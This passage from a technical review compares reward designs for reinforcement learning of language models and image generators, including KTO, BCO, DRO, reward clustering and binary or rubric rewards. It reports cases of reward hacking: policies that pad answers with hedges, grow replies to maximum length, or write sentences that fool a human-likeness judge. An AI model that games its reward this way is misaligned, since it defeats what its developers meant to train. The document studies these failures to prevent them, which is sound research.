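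Target compression became the most common way to train on unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This method trains the network on compressed values instead of raw ones. A square root, for example, would turn 1,600 and 25 into 40 and 5, which narrows the gap without erasing it. Agent57, which used target compression, succeeded in 57 games in 2020, a milestone that *Learning to Play* (2026) lists.

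*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests the effect of scale alone by multiplying all the rewards in a simple game called Catch by a constant. The scores are averages over 12 runs:

| Rewards multiplied by | Ordinary training (A2C) | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art fixed training when the rewards were too large but not when they were too small. Clipping at ±1 would leave the tiny rewards unchanged, whereas DQN's original rule would make all three versions of the game identical. In GRPO, group normalization already removes differences in scale, so the main reason for DQN's coarse rewards does not apply.

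### Binary rewards from vision-language models

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are often wrong, unlike game scores. Their agents followed written instructions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and in two simpler virtual worlds, Minigrid and Crafter. A vision-language model converted the agent's behavior and the instruction into vectors. The reward was the vectors' cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

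Many wrong behaviors got high similarity scores. The scores stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction, played the behavior backwards or swapped the order of two tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by altering a reward that had no errors. In one version they removed the reward from some of the correct places, and in another they kept all the correct rewards and added small ones of 0.1 in wrong places. The false positives hurt learning more. Rad and colleagues found the same in their programming experiment when few answers were good.

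Huang and colleagues therefore replace the similarity score with a binary reward. An agent gets +1 the first time its similarity to an instruction exceeds a threshold, and nothing more for that instruction. They set the threshold at a value that a large share of successful examples exceed, such as 90%, which directly limits false negatives. The number of false positives depends on how often wrong behavior also exceeds the threshold, which they cannot estimate from successful examples.

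The full method, BIMI (binary mutual information), also subtracts the share of recent time steps in which the agent passed the threshold for that instruction. If the agent passes 80% of the time, the reward falls from 1 to 0.2. This removes most of the reward for false positives that the policy learns to produce constantly, but also for correct behavior that is just as frequent.

| Reward from the vision-language model | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
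|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity, based on the current image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Same, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Same, full BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, based on recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Same, binary | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Same, full BIMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |

Huang and colleagues report that the binary reward alone improved scores by 36.5% on average, but almost all of this came from Minigrid. In Crafter, every version did much worse than using no vision-language reward. The two combinations of BIMI with a bonus for exploring new situations gave the best results in Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, the combinations scored only 11.0 and 13.1, compared with 19.7 for the bonus alone.

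The experiment also changes both the number of reward levels and how often an agent can collect a reward. Earlier methods kept rewarding an agent while its similarity was high, up to a maximum, so it could collect the same false reward repeatedly. Giving each reward only once would prevent this even with continuous scores. Huang and colleagues add that their tasks, which have very few natural rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

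### KTO's reference point

Chatbot users seldom compare two answers, but they often click thumbs up or down on one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains a language model directly on such labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

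KTO uses a fixed set of answers and no separate reward model. In its place is an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the starting model. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely. The same quantity appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), an older method for pairs of answers with the loss

−log σ(β[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)]).

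This loss is the usual one for reward models, but with implicit rewards in place of scores. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

KTO's loss for a single answer is

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the answer is good, and

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is bad.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1. The reference point z₀ is, in theory, the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. Sampling enough new answers to measure it would be slow, so the training program estimates it from mismatched pairs. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, averages r over these pairs and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

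The reference point z₀ works as an adjustable threshold on the implicit reward, and training pushes good answers above it and bad answers below it. If a crude change makes a good answer more likely but also moves the policy far from the starting model on other text, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. The labels, not z₀, determine which answers are good, so a developer who has scores instead of labels needs a separate cut-off to convert them.

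KTO also does nearly the opposite of a deadband, because answers near its threshold have the most influence on training and those far from it have almost none. With z = β(r − z₀), the gradient is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.10 at z = ±2 and 0.007 at z = ±5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this weighting protects training from noise, since a "good" answer with a very negative implicit reward may have the wrong label. If the label is right, however, KTO may fail to learn from that answer.

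### The moving shift in Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived a similar method from DPO. Write R for βr. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the loss

−log σ(R − δ) for a good answer and −log σ(δ − R) for a bad one,

where δ is a shift that moves during training. The connection to DPO follows from the inequality σ(a)σ(b) < σ(a + b), which holds for any a and b. With a = R_good − δ and b = δ − R_bad, the shift cancels from the sum a + b, so

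−log σ(R_good − δ) − log σ(δ − R_bad) > −log σ(R_good − R_bad).

The right side is DPO's loss, so reducing the binary loss lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, even though BCO never compares two answers directly.

δ affects how close the two losses are. If a good answer has R = 5 and a bad one R = 3, DPO's loss is 0.13. The binary loss is 3.06 with δ = 0, because both answers are classified as good, but only 0.63 with δ = 4, the midpoint between the two R values. Jung and colleagues prove that the midpoint is the best choice for a pair. In training they use the midpoint between the average R of good answers and the average R of bad answers, smoothed over time.

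Jung and colleagues also criticize KTO for not letting its reference point fall below zero. For answers sampled from the starting model, the average of r is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If good answers average −1 and bad answers −3, BCO moves its threshold to −2, while KTO's stays at zero or higher. They argue that KTO's limit holds the policy too close to the starting model.

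BCO also keeps learning from difficult examples. For a good answer five units below the threshold, the gradient weight is 0.99 in BCO and 0.007 in KTO. BCO is therefore better suited to difficult examples with correct labels, but wrong labels affect it more.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on the same answers by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. They trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Without earlier fine-tuning on example answers, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. With earlier fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well.

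The largest gaps were on standard tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT:

| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt | KTO without z₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 49.0 |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's mathematics score by 4.0 points and its reasoning score by 3.6, but KTO still did better than DPO. Replacing KTO's S-shaped function with log σ, which does not flatten for difficult examples, lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points. In this experiment, ignoring extreme examples affected scores more than moving the threshold.

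Ethayarajh and colleagues tested an even simpler method, a version of PPO run on the same fixed data with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

Jung and colleagues got less favorable results for KTO in the 2025 version of their paper. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using three random seeds per setting. KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well as DPO. BCO uses the same log σ function that had hurt KTO in the earlier experiment, so the two papers' results conflict on which loss shape works better.

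Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues kept the training settings the same for all methods, apart from the number of passes through the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, but they too used DPO's default rate in their main comparison.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preferences have little noise and few contradictions. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model wrote B more than 58 times as often as A, the ideal policy still produces B, the minority's choice, more often. KTO's update raises the likelihood of A relative to B when good and bad answers have equal weight.

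### Direct reward optimization

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, developed a method that keeps the numerical scores. Direct reward optimization (DRO) minimizes

½ [s(x, y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]²,

where s is the score, V(x) is a baseline that a second network learns for each prompt, and τ limits how far the policy moves. If τ is 1 and the baseline is 2, an answer that scores 3 should become 2.7 times as likely as before, and one that scores 2.1 only 1.1 times as likely. An answer slightly above average therefore has a small effect instead of counting as fully good. The baseline also absorbs any constant that a reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt.

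Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one, with margins of error of about one percentage point. They tried three values of KTO's main setting and used the best, but ran DRO with its default.

These results favor numerical scores, but they do not isolate the effect of binarizing, because DRO also differs from KTO in its loss and uses an additional network for the baseline. When Richemond and colleagues gave a whole batch the same baseline, the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1% in shorter runs, so part of DRO's advantage probably comes from the separate baselines. Both models were small, and DRO's lead over KTO was narrower with the larger one.

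The labelling method may also have put KTO at a disadvantage. An answer was labelled good if its score exceeded the average of its batch of 32, which contained answers to different prompts. The scores had a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset, so if batches are random, the average of the other 31 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18. An answer that scores 0.1 above the overall average would then be labelled good in about 71% of batches and bad in the rest.

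### What happens to middling answers

Jung and colleagues also tested binary labels on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They labeled answers rated 4 as good and all others as bad, so a 3 got the same label as a 0. For DPO, they treated the higher-rated of two answers as preferred and dropped ties. If two answers are rated 3 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the 3, while the binary methods train it to make both less likely.

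BCO beat DPO on all four models even though its binary labels lost the distinctions between middling answers. KTO beat DPO only on smaller models. DPO also ignores part of the ratings, because it treats a 4 against a 3 the same as a 4 against a 0. The experiment therefore compares two ways of simplifying the ratings, rather than binary labels with the full scale.

When preference pairs are split into good and bad examples, the better of two poor answers to a prompt counts as good, and the worse of two excellent answers counts as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive. For numerical scores, they suggest using a cut-off and giving extreme scores more weight. Answers just above or below the cut-off would then have little influence, much as in a deadband with soft edges.

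A fixed cut-off can also make labels depend on the prompt. In an earlier version of their paper, Jung and colleagues counted only answers with the top score of 5 as good. Some kinds of question then had almost no good answers, so a model could partly predict the label from the question alone. The moving shift δ is the same for all prompts, so it cannot correct these differences by itself. Reweighting the examples to correct for them raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2% to 14.8%. The shift alone raised it to 13.8%, and both together raised it to 16.2%.

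Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can preserve more information, because different users may disagree about the same answer. Suppose a share p of them like it, and the dataset has equally many good and bad labels. BCO's loss is then lowest when

R − δ = log[p / (1 − p)],

which is 0.2 for p = 55% and 2.2 for p = 90%. A middling answer stays near the threshold. With equal weights, KTO's gradient is instead proportional to (2p − 1)σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is positive for every z if p is above 50%. KTO therefore keeps raising an answer that 55% of users like, only more slowly than one that 90% like. If a developer averages the ratings first and then applies a cut-off, both answers simply count as good, and neither method can recover the difference.

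## Reinforcement learning experiments with discretized scores

KTO, BCO and DRO learn from a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new ones and can find errors in the reward model that no existing answer would reveal. Viswanathan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether coarse scores make such errors harder to exploit. Their method, reward clustering, uses an existing neural reward model without retraining it and gives answers with similar scores the same reward.

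### How reward clustering works

The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives each one a score μ. Clustering then takes four steps:

1. The reward model scores every answer T more times with dropout on. The spread of these scores around μ gives each answer a standard deviation σ.
2. For each pair of answers, the program calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a tolerance Δ.
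3. The program starts with every answer in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters. It allows a merger only if every pair in the merged cluster has a probability above a cut-off p\*.
4. The program sorts the clusters by their mean score and replaces each answer's score with the rank of its cluster: 0, 1, 2 and so on.

GRPO then normalizes the ranks as it would any other reward. The probability in the second step treats the scores as independent and normally distributed. With d = μᵢ − μⱼ and v = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), it is

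P(|rᵢ − rⱼ| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − d)/v) − Φ((−Δ − d)/v).

Seven of the answers to the Wimbledon question illustrate this. If Δ is 10, p\* is 0.8 and every score has a dropout standard deviation of 1, two answers can share a cluster when their scores differ by less than 8.8. Three winners, with Skywork scores of −1.3, −1.7 and −8.2, form the upper cluster. The lower cluster contains two more winners, at −15.4 and −19.3, and two wrong answers, at −18.8 and −21.9. The raw scores ranked one of these wrong answers above a winner, and clustering turns that mistake into a tie. But it also ties three pairs in the lower cluster that the raw scores had ranked correctly.

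Clustering is a deadband on score differences, so it sometimes separates answers with nearly equal scores. The ranks also don't reflect the size of the gap between clusters. A group that splits into two clusters 9 points apart gets the same rewards as one that splits the same way with a gap of 90 points.

Greater dropout uncertainty narrows the band in reward clustering, whereas a control engineer would widen a dead zone as noise increases. More uncertainty lowers the probability that two scores are close, so fewer answers merge. If the dropout standard deviation in the example rises from 1 to 3, the largest permitted difference falls from 8.8 to 6.4. Above a standard deviation of about 5.5, even two identical scores stay in separate clusters. When the standard deviation is small, the method is nearly the same as a fixed band of width Δ.

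The method's four settings are Δ, p\*, the dropout rate and the number of dropout samples. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p\* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had marked which answers were equally good. They used the values from the example for both Skywork models, and a Δ of 5 and a p\* of 0.6 for GRM. The extra scoring slowed GRPO training from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts a minute, which increased the running time by 15%.

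Changing the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference to the quality of the clusters. This would make sense if the clusters depended mainly on Δ, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Its average for Skywork V1 with the default four samples is 70.9, while the main results list 74.9 for what should be the same setting. The raw scores reach 70.8, so clustering had hardly any effect in this comparison.

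### Ranking answers of equal quality

The first test involved no training and used the "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark. Each prompt in the subset has one or more right answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues assumed all right answers to a prompt were equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. They put each prompt's scores on a common scale and counted two scores as tied if they differed by no more than about 10% of the spread. The next table shows the average of discriminative ability and specificity, followed by the benchmark's own score.

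| Reward model | Raw | Clipping | Median threshold | Clustering | Benchmark score, raw | Benchmark score, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 80.6 | 67.7 | 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 43.7 |

Clustering had the best average for all four reward models. The median threshold had a lower average than the raw scores for each model, so making scores coarser does not help by itself. The position of the cuts matters, and the median threshold separated all the right answers from all the wrong ones on only 2.9% of prompts.

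Clustering lowered every reward model's score on the benchmark's own measure. Sixty percent of that score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, so a prompt fails if even one right answer ties with a wrong one. With GRM, the share of prompts that passed fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones, and clustering improved this part for three of the four models.

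Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the benchmark tolerates too much oversensitivity, because training responds to small differences that the benchmark ignores. The criticism is fair, but their own average can rise even when a reward model gets worse at ranking answers. GRM's large gain came from specificity, which rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, while discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Clustering therefore failed to rank about one in six pairs of right and wrong answers, compared with one in 33 for the raw scores. Training a policy on the clustered scores is the only way to tell whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

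### A planted preference for hedging

For the second test, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts with precise instructions, such as formatting rules that a program can check. They sorted the answers by whether each followed the instructions and whether it used hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe", or confident language.

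Most training pairs for the reward models contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest, 10% of the pairs in one dataset and 20% in the other, contrasted two equally correct answers and favored the hedged one. A reward model trained on either dataset learns a simple, fixed error, which is a preference for hedged answers.

Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they filled their answers with hedges at the expense of the task. With 10%, correctness still declined, but the hedging was less obviously excessive. One prompt was a riddle whose answer the policy took to be a casino. After 112 steps with raw scores, the policy attached "possibly due to" to one statement after another. With clustered scores, it gave exactly the same plain answer at steps 64 and 112.

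With clustering, the policy still hedged somewhat more than before, but correctness did not decline. This is consistent with how a deadband treats a small fixed error.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20% hedging pairs. They suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping removes part of the reward for correctness instead of the reward for hedging, but they did not test this explanation. Clipping around a running mean had also failed in Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments. A developer who does not know how large a reward model's flaws are could not have predicted whether clipping would work.

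The experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of coarse scores on reward hacking, because the researchers knew exactly what the error was and ran each setting three times. However, it covers only one kind of error, which is easy for a policy to learn.

### Training with four existing reward models

In the third test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the four existing reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations with chatbots. The reward models scored everything, and no program checked the answers during training. The researchers tried a low and a high KL penalty, with three random seeds each, and measured the results on tests of mathematics and instruction following. These are the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model solved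 47.2%:

| Reward model | Low penalty, raw | Low penalty, clustered | High penalty, raw | High penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

In 24 comparisons across the three tests, Viswanathan and colleagues count ten clear improvements, 14 results without a clear difference and "*zero* regressions (up to significance)". Because of that qualification, they don't count the fall in the average from 51.6 to 33.4 with Skywork V2 and the high penalty as a regression. The three clustered runs differed so much that the two ranges overlap.

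The numbers fit two runs near 50% and one near 1%. In the failed run, the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question that followed them. Policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering did not create the problem. Three runs are too few to tell whether clustering makes it more or less common. "No significant regression" is a weak claim here because even an 18-point fall did not count as significant.

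The ten improvements are stronger evidence. If clustering had no effect, chance would produce about one improvement this clear in 24 comparisons. The comparisons are not fully independent, though, because each trained policy was evaluated on all three tests.

Clustering improved mathematics results most where training on the raw scores had damaged the model. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores reduced the MATH result to about 20%, and clustering recovered much of the loss without reaching the starting level. With GRM and the low KL penalty, clustering raised the result from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the starting model. Raising the KL penalty while keeping the raw scores helped GRM more, bringing the result to 48.5%. For the two Skywork models, whose raw scores had already improved the policy, clustering added at most 1.6 points and twice gave a lower result than the raw scores.

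This evidence suggests that clustering helps most when the reward model is poor. The experiment compares clustered scores only with raw ones, so it doesn't show that clustering is the best remedy. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also keeps small score differences from becoming large advantages, and it requires no extra scoring. Viswanathan and colleagues tested only one policy model and one training algorithm, and they warn that discretizing may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches.

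### Binary rewards for a companion chatbot

Emotional conversation is a harder case for a reward model, since no program can check whether a reply was comforting. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model as a companion chatbot. They compared rewards from WorldPM-72B, a reward model that outputs a continuous score, with rewards from a generative judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a reply is better than a reference answer.

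WorldPM predicted preferences slightly better on test data but was much easier to exploit. The policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the preference data, in which the better reply was usually longer.

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to WorldPM's reward. The first was to compare each reply with a reference answer and use the probability that the reply was better. This postponed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second was to replace this probability with a yes or no. They report that the binary reward delayed hacking further and gave better results than the continuous one, but they show this only with training curves and give no figure for the delay.

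For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the probability of beating a reference answer is the S-shaped function of the score difference that Fu and colleagues recommend. The comparison in *Echo-N1* is therefore close to a direct test of a smooth limit against a hard threshold. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why the threshold might do better. Suppose three replies in a group all exploit the reward model's preference for length, and their scores exceed the reference answer's by 4, 5 and 6:

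| Lead over the reference | Advantage from raw scores | S-shaped reward | Resulting advantage | Binary reward | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.982 | −1.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |

The S-shaped function compresses the differences almost to nothing, but group normalization enlarges them again, so the longest reply is still strongly reinforced. This rescaling could also help explain why the S-shaped function helped less with GRPO than with PPO in Fu and colleagues' experiments. With the binary reward, the three replies tie and the group has no effect. When only some of the replies beat the reference, however, the binary reward can still favor length, because extra length can lift a reply over the threshold. That may be why hacking still occurred, though later.

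Other results in the same paper show that a binary reward can be hacked as thoroughly as a continuous one. Zhang and colleagues also wanted replies that sounded human, so they gave each reply a reward of 1 if a judge model classified it as human-written and 0 if not. When they prompted a leading general-purpose model to be the judge, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They then trained their own judge, which received only the reply and not the conversation before it. This judge was about 91% accurate on test data, but the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not follow from the conversation. No choice of threshold could have fixed this, because the judge lacked the information it needed. Only a judge that also received the conversation was usable in training.

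In one experiment in *Echo-N1*, a finer reward worked better than a binary one. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generative judge with a binary reward for picking the right answer, its training score soon stopped rising and its accuracy on new data declined. The judge improved steadily when they multiplied this reward by a number between 0 and 1 for the quality and format of its reasoning. Wrong answers still earned nothing, so the finer scale applied only among correct decisions. The multiplication also added information about the reasoning, so the gain does not come from the finer scale alone.

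### Win rates in image generation

Reward hacking also occurs in image generators trained with GRPO. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on the learned reward model HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, while training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones even though the scores rose throughout. They blame group normalization for enlarging tiny gaps between the scores of similar images, and call the result an "illusory advantage".

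Their solution replaces scores with comparisons. A second learned model looks at two images at a time and picks the better one. The reward for image i in a group of G is its win rate,

wᵢ = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1).

Each comparison keeps the direction of the difference and discards its size. Wang and colleagues report less reward hacking and a 5.84% improvement on UniGenBench, a benchmark they created to test whether images match their prompts. The gains were largest for rendering text (12.69%) and for prompts that require logical reasoning (12.04%).

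They list the larger variance of win rates as one reason for the improvement, but group normalization cancels any change of scale. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The advantages then run from −1.43 to 1.43 in every group, however much or little the images differ. If every comparison has a winner, the eight win rates cannot all be equal, because each image would need 3.5 of the 28 wins.

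Win rates therefore always produce a full-sized update, even when all the answers are equally good, whereas reward clustering can turn such a group into a tie and leave it out of the update. A more plausible reason for the improvement, as Wang and colleagues also argue, is that comparing two similar images is easier than giving each a precise score. Win rates also limit the influence of an outlier. Since the method changes the judge as well as the form of the reward, its results are better evidence for comparisons than for coarse rewards.

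### Partial credit from rules

Many training programs use a rule instead of a learned reward model, such as checking whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the answer key. The rule contains little noise, so these experiments mainly show how much information a coarse reward loses and how much partial credit adds to the opportunities for hacking.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the loss was severe. A 32-billion-parameter model tried hard competition problems eight times each and got 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt at every problem failed, so the policy did not change. All of the learning took place in the remaining steps, and Verma was about to stop the run before noticing that their average reward was 0.48.

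A flat reward curve can mean that the model has learned all it can or that the answers within each group are getting the same reward. Verma recommends recording the share of groups in which this happens, since a high share indicates the second problem. The remedy is partial credit, which scores a near miss higher than nonsense, so that a group of failures still contains a signal. Partial credit works best when the finer measure is itself the goal. For example, when a model has to mark an object in a picture, the reward can be the overlap between its box and the correct one.

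Giving partial credit on a looser measure encourages reward hacking. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, and rewarded it using F1, which measures how many words its answer shared with the correct one. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the answer contains. If the correct answer has two words, a six-word answer that includes both has an F1 of 0.5 but is not an exact match. During training, the F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A binary reward for exact matches would have reflected this decline.

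Adding rewards for good search habits made the problem worse, because the agent improved its habits while its answers deteriorated. The formula that worked made the extra rewards depend on the answer:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (extra rewards).

The extra rewards have zero weight when F1 is 0, 31% weight when it is 0.5, and 73% weight when it is 1. This works like a soft threshold on correctness, with finer distinctions above it. *Echo-N1* used a hard version of the same idea to train its judge.

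Sahoo (2025) compared binary and continuous rewards in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*. The binary reward gave 1 for the right answer to a school mathematics problem, plus a small bonus for the required format. The continuous reward combined four measures: how close the answer was to the correct number, how probable the model's own text was, how much the solution looked like step-by-step reasoning, and whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. Two mixed schedules moved gradually from one reward to the other.

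| Reward | Correct answers | Stability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 |
| Continuous, then binary | 33% | 0.755 |
| Binary, then continuous | 33% | 0.904 |

The paper's summary favors the mixed schedules for speed and stability, but the binary reward produced the most correct answers. The paper calculates stability as 1/(1 + variance of the reward), which does not measure whether the policy learned steadily. This formula almost guarantees a lower figure for a reward that jumps between 0 and 1. The policy trained on the continuous reward quickly improved on the easier components of that reward, such as the probability of its own text, but did not solve more problems.

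Sahoo trained a 4-billion-parameter model once with each reward, for only 200 steps, and tested it on 100 problems. A gap of 12 points is less than twice its standard error on a test of that size. The result is also better evidence about the choice of components than about continuous rewards in general, since two of the four components measured style. A continuous reward based only on the distance from the right number might have done better.

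### Combining many binary judgments

A rubric is an alternative to a single binary reward or a single continuous score. It lists separate criteria for a good answer, such as naming the right diagnosis or warning about a side effect, and a judge decides yes or no on each. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This reward can take more values than a single yes-or-no judgment, but an answer gains nothing by satisfying a criterion more emphatically than the judge requires.

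Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make this reward finer still. In their experiments GPT-5.5 judged every criterion, and a small learned network combined the verdicts into a continuous estimate of quality. The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a student's ability from the questions the student got right. The probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

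P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where bⱼ is the difficulty of the criterion and aⱼ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given that quality is normally distributed around zero.

Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2. Both have a = 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easy criterion has an estimated quality of 0.43, and one that meets only the hard criterion has 0.62. If the criteria carry equal points, the usual sum gives both answers the same reward.

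Yazdani and colleagues compared the two rewards by training three policies with GRPO and measuring the percentage of criteria they met, averaged over four datasets. With Qwen3.5-4B, the finer reward did better by 1.7 points. On the medical and science datasets, its advantage was 2.8 to 5.6 points for all but the easiest criteria. The finer reward made almost no difference with the other two policies: it was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7 points may be partly due to chance.

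The finer reward reduced ties by 2% to 58%, depending on the dataset and policy. Ties are a concern with rubrics because between 52% and 81% of the criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. When the judge repeated its verdicts three times, an average of 1.3% differed from the majority, so a coarser reward would have had little random error to suppress.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the finer reward with a less reliable judge by corrupting some verdicts and measuring how closely the resulting advantages matched the originals. When the errors affected only some of the criteria, the finer reward preserved the advantages better than the plain share of criteria met, by 1.3 to 5.1 points of similarity. When errors affected all criteria at random, or when the judge became more lenient towards longer answers, the plain share did better by about one point. A policy can also learn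 to exploit leniency towards length, as WorldPM's policy did.

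## Experiments with deadbands and ties

Reward clustering and the other methods in the last section change the score of a whole answer. A deadband can also apply to single words within an answer, or to the preference pairs used to train a reward model. The word-level version is named after Schmitt's circuit. Researchers who work on preference pairs usually call the neutral cases ties.

### A Schmitt trigger without memory

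*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make language models safe without making them refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model must distinguish acetaminophen, a common painkiller, from acetomorphine, a name for heroin. The paper argues that labeling a whole answer as chosen or rejected is too crude, because only parts of it may matter for safety. It therefore uses a mask to select which tokens (words or parts of words) to train on.

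Tan and colleagues define two masks. The first has a single threshold b. It keeps a token from a chosen answer if its reward is above b, and a token from a rejected answer if its reward is at or below b. Training ignores all other tokens. With a perfect reward model b would be 0, but real reward models are biased, so they normally set b to the average reward of the batch. In one example, a rejected answer contains the wrong conclusion that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, and the mask hides much of the reasoning but keeps that conclusion.

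The second mask, which they base on the Schmitt trigger, adds an offset δ. If rₜ is the reward of token t, the mask is

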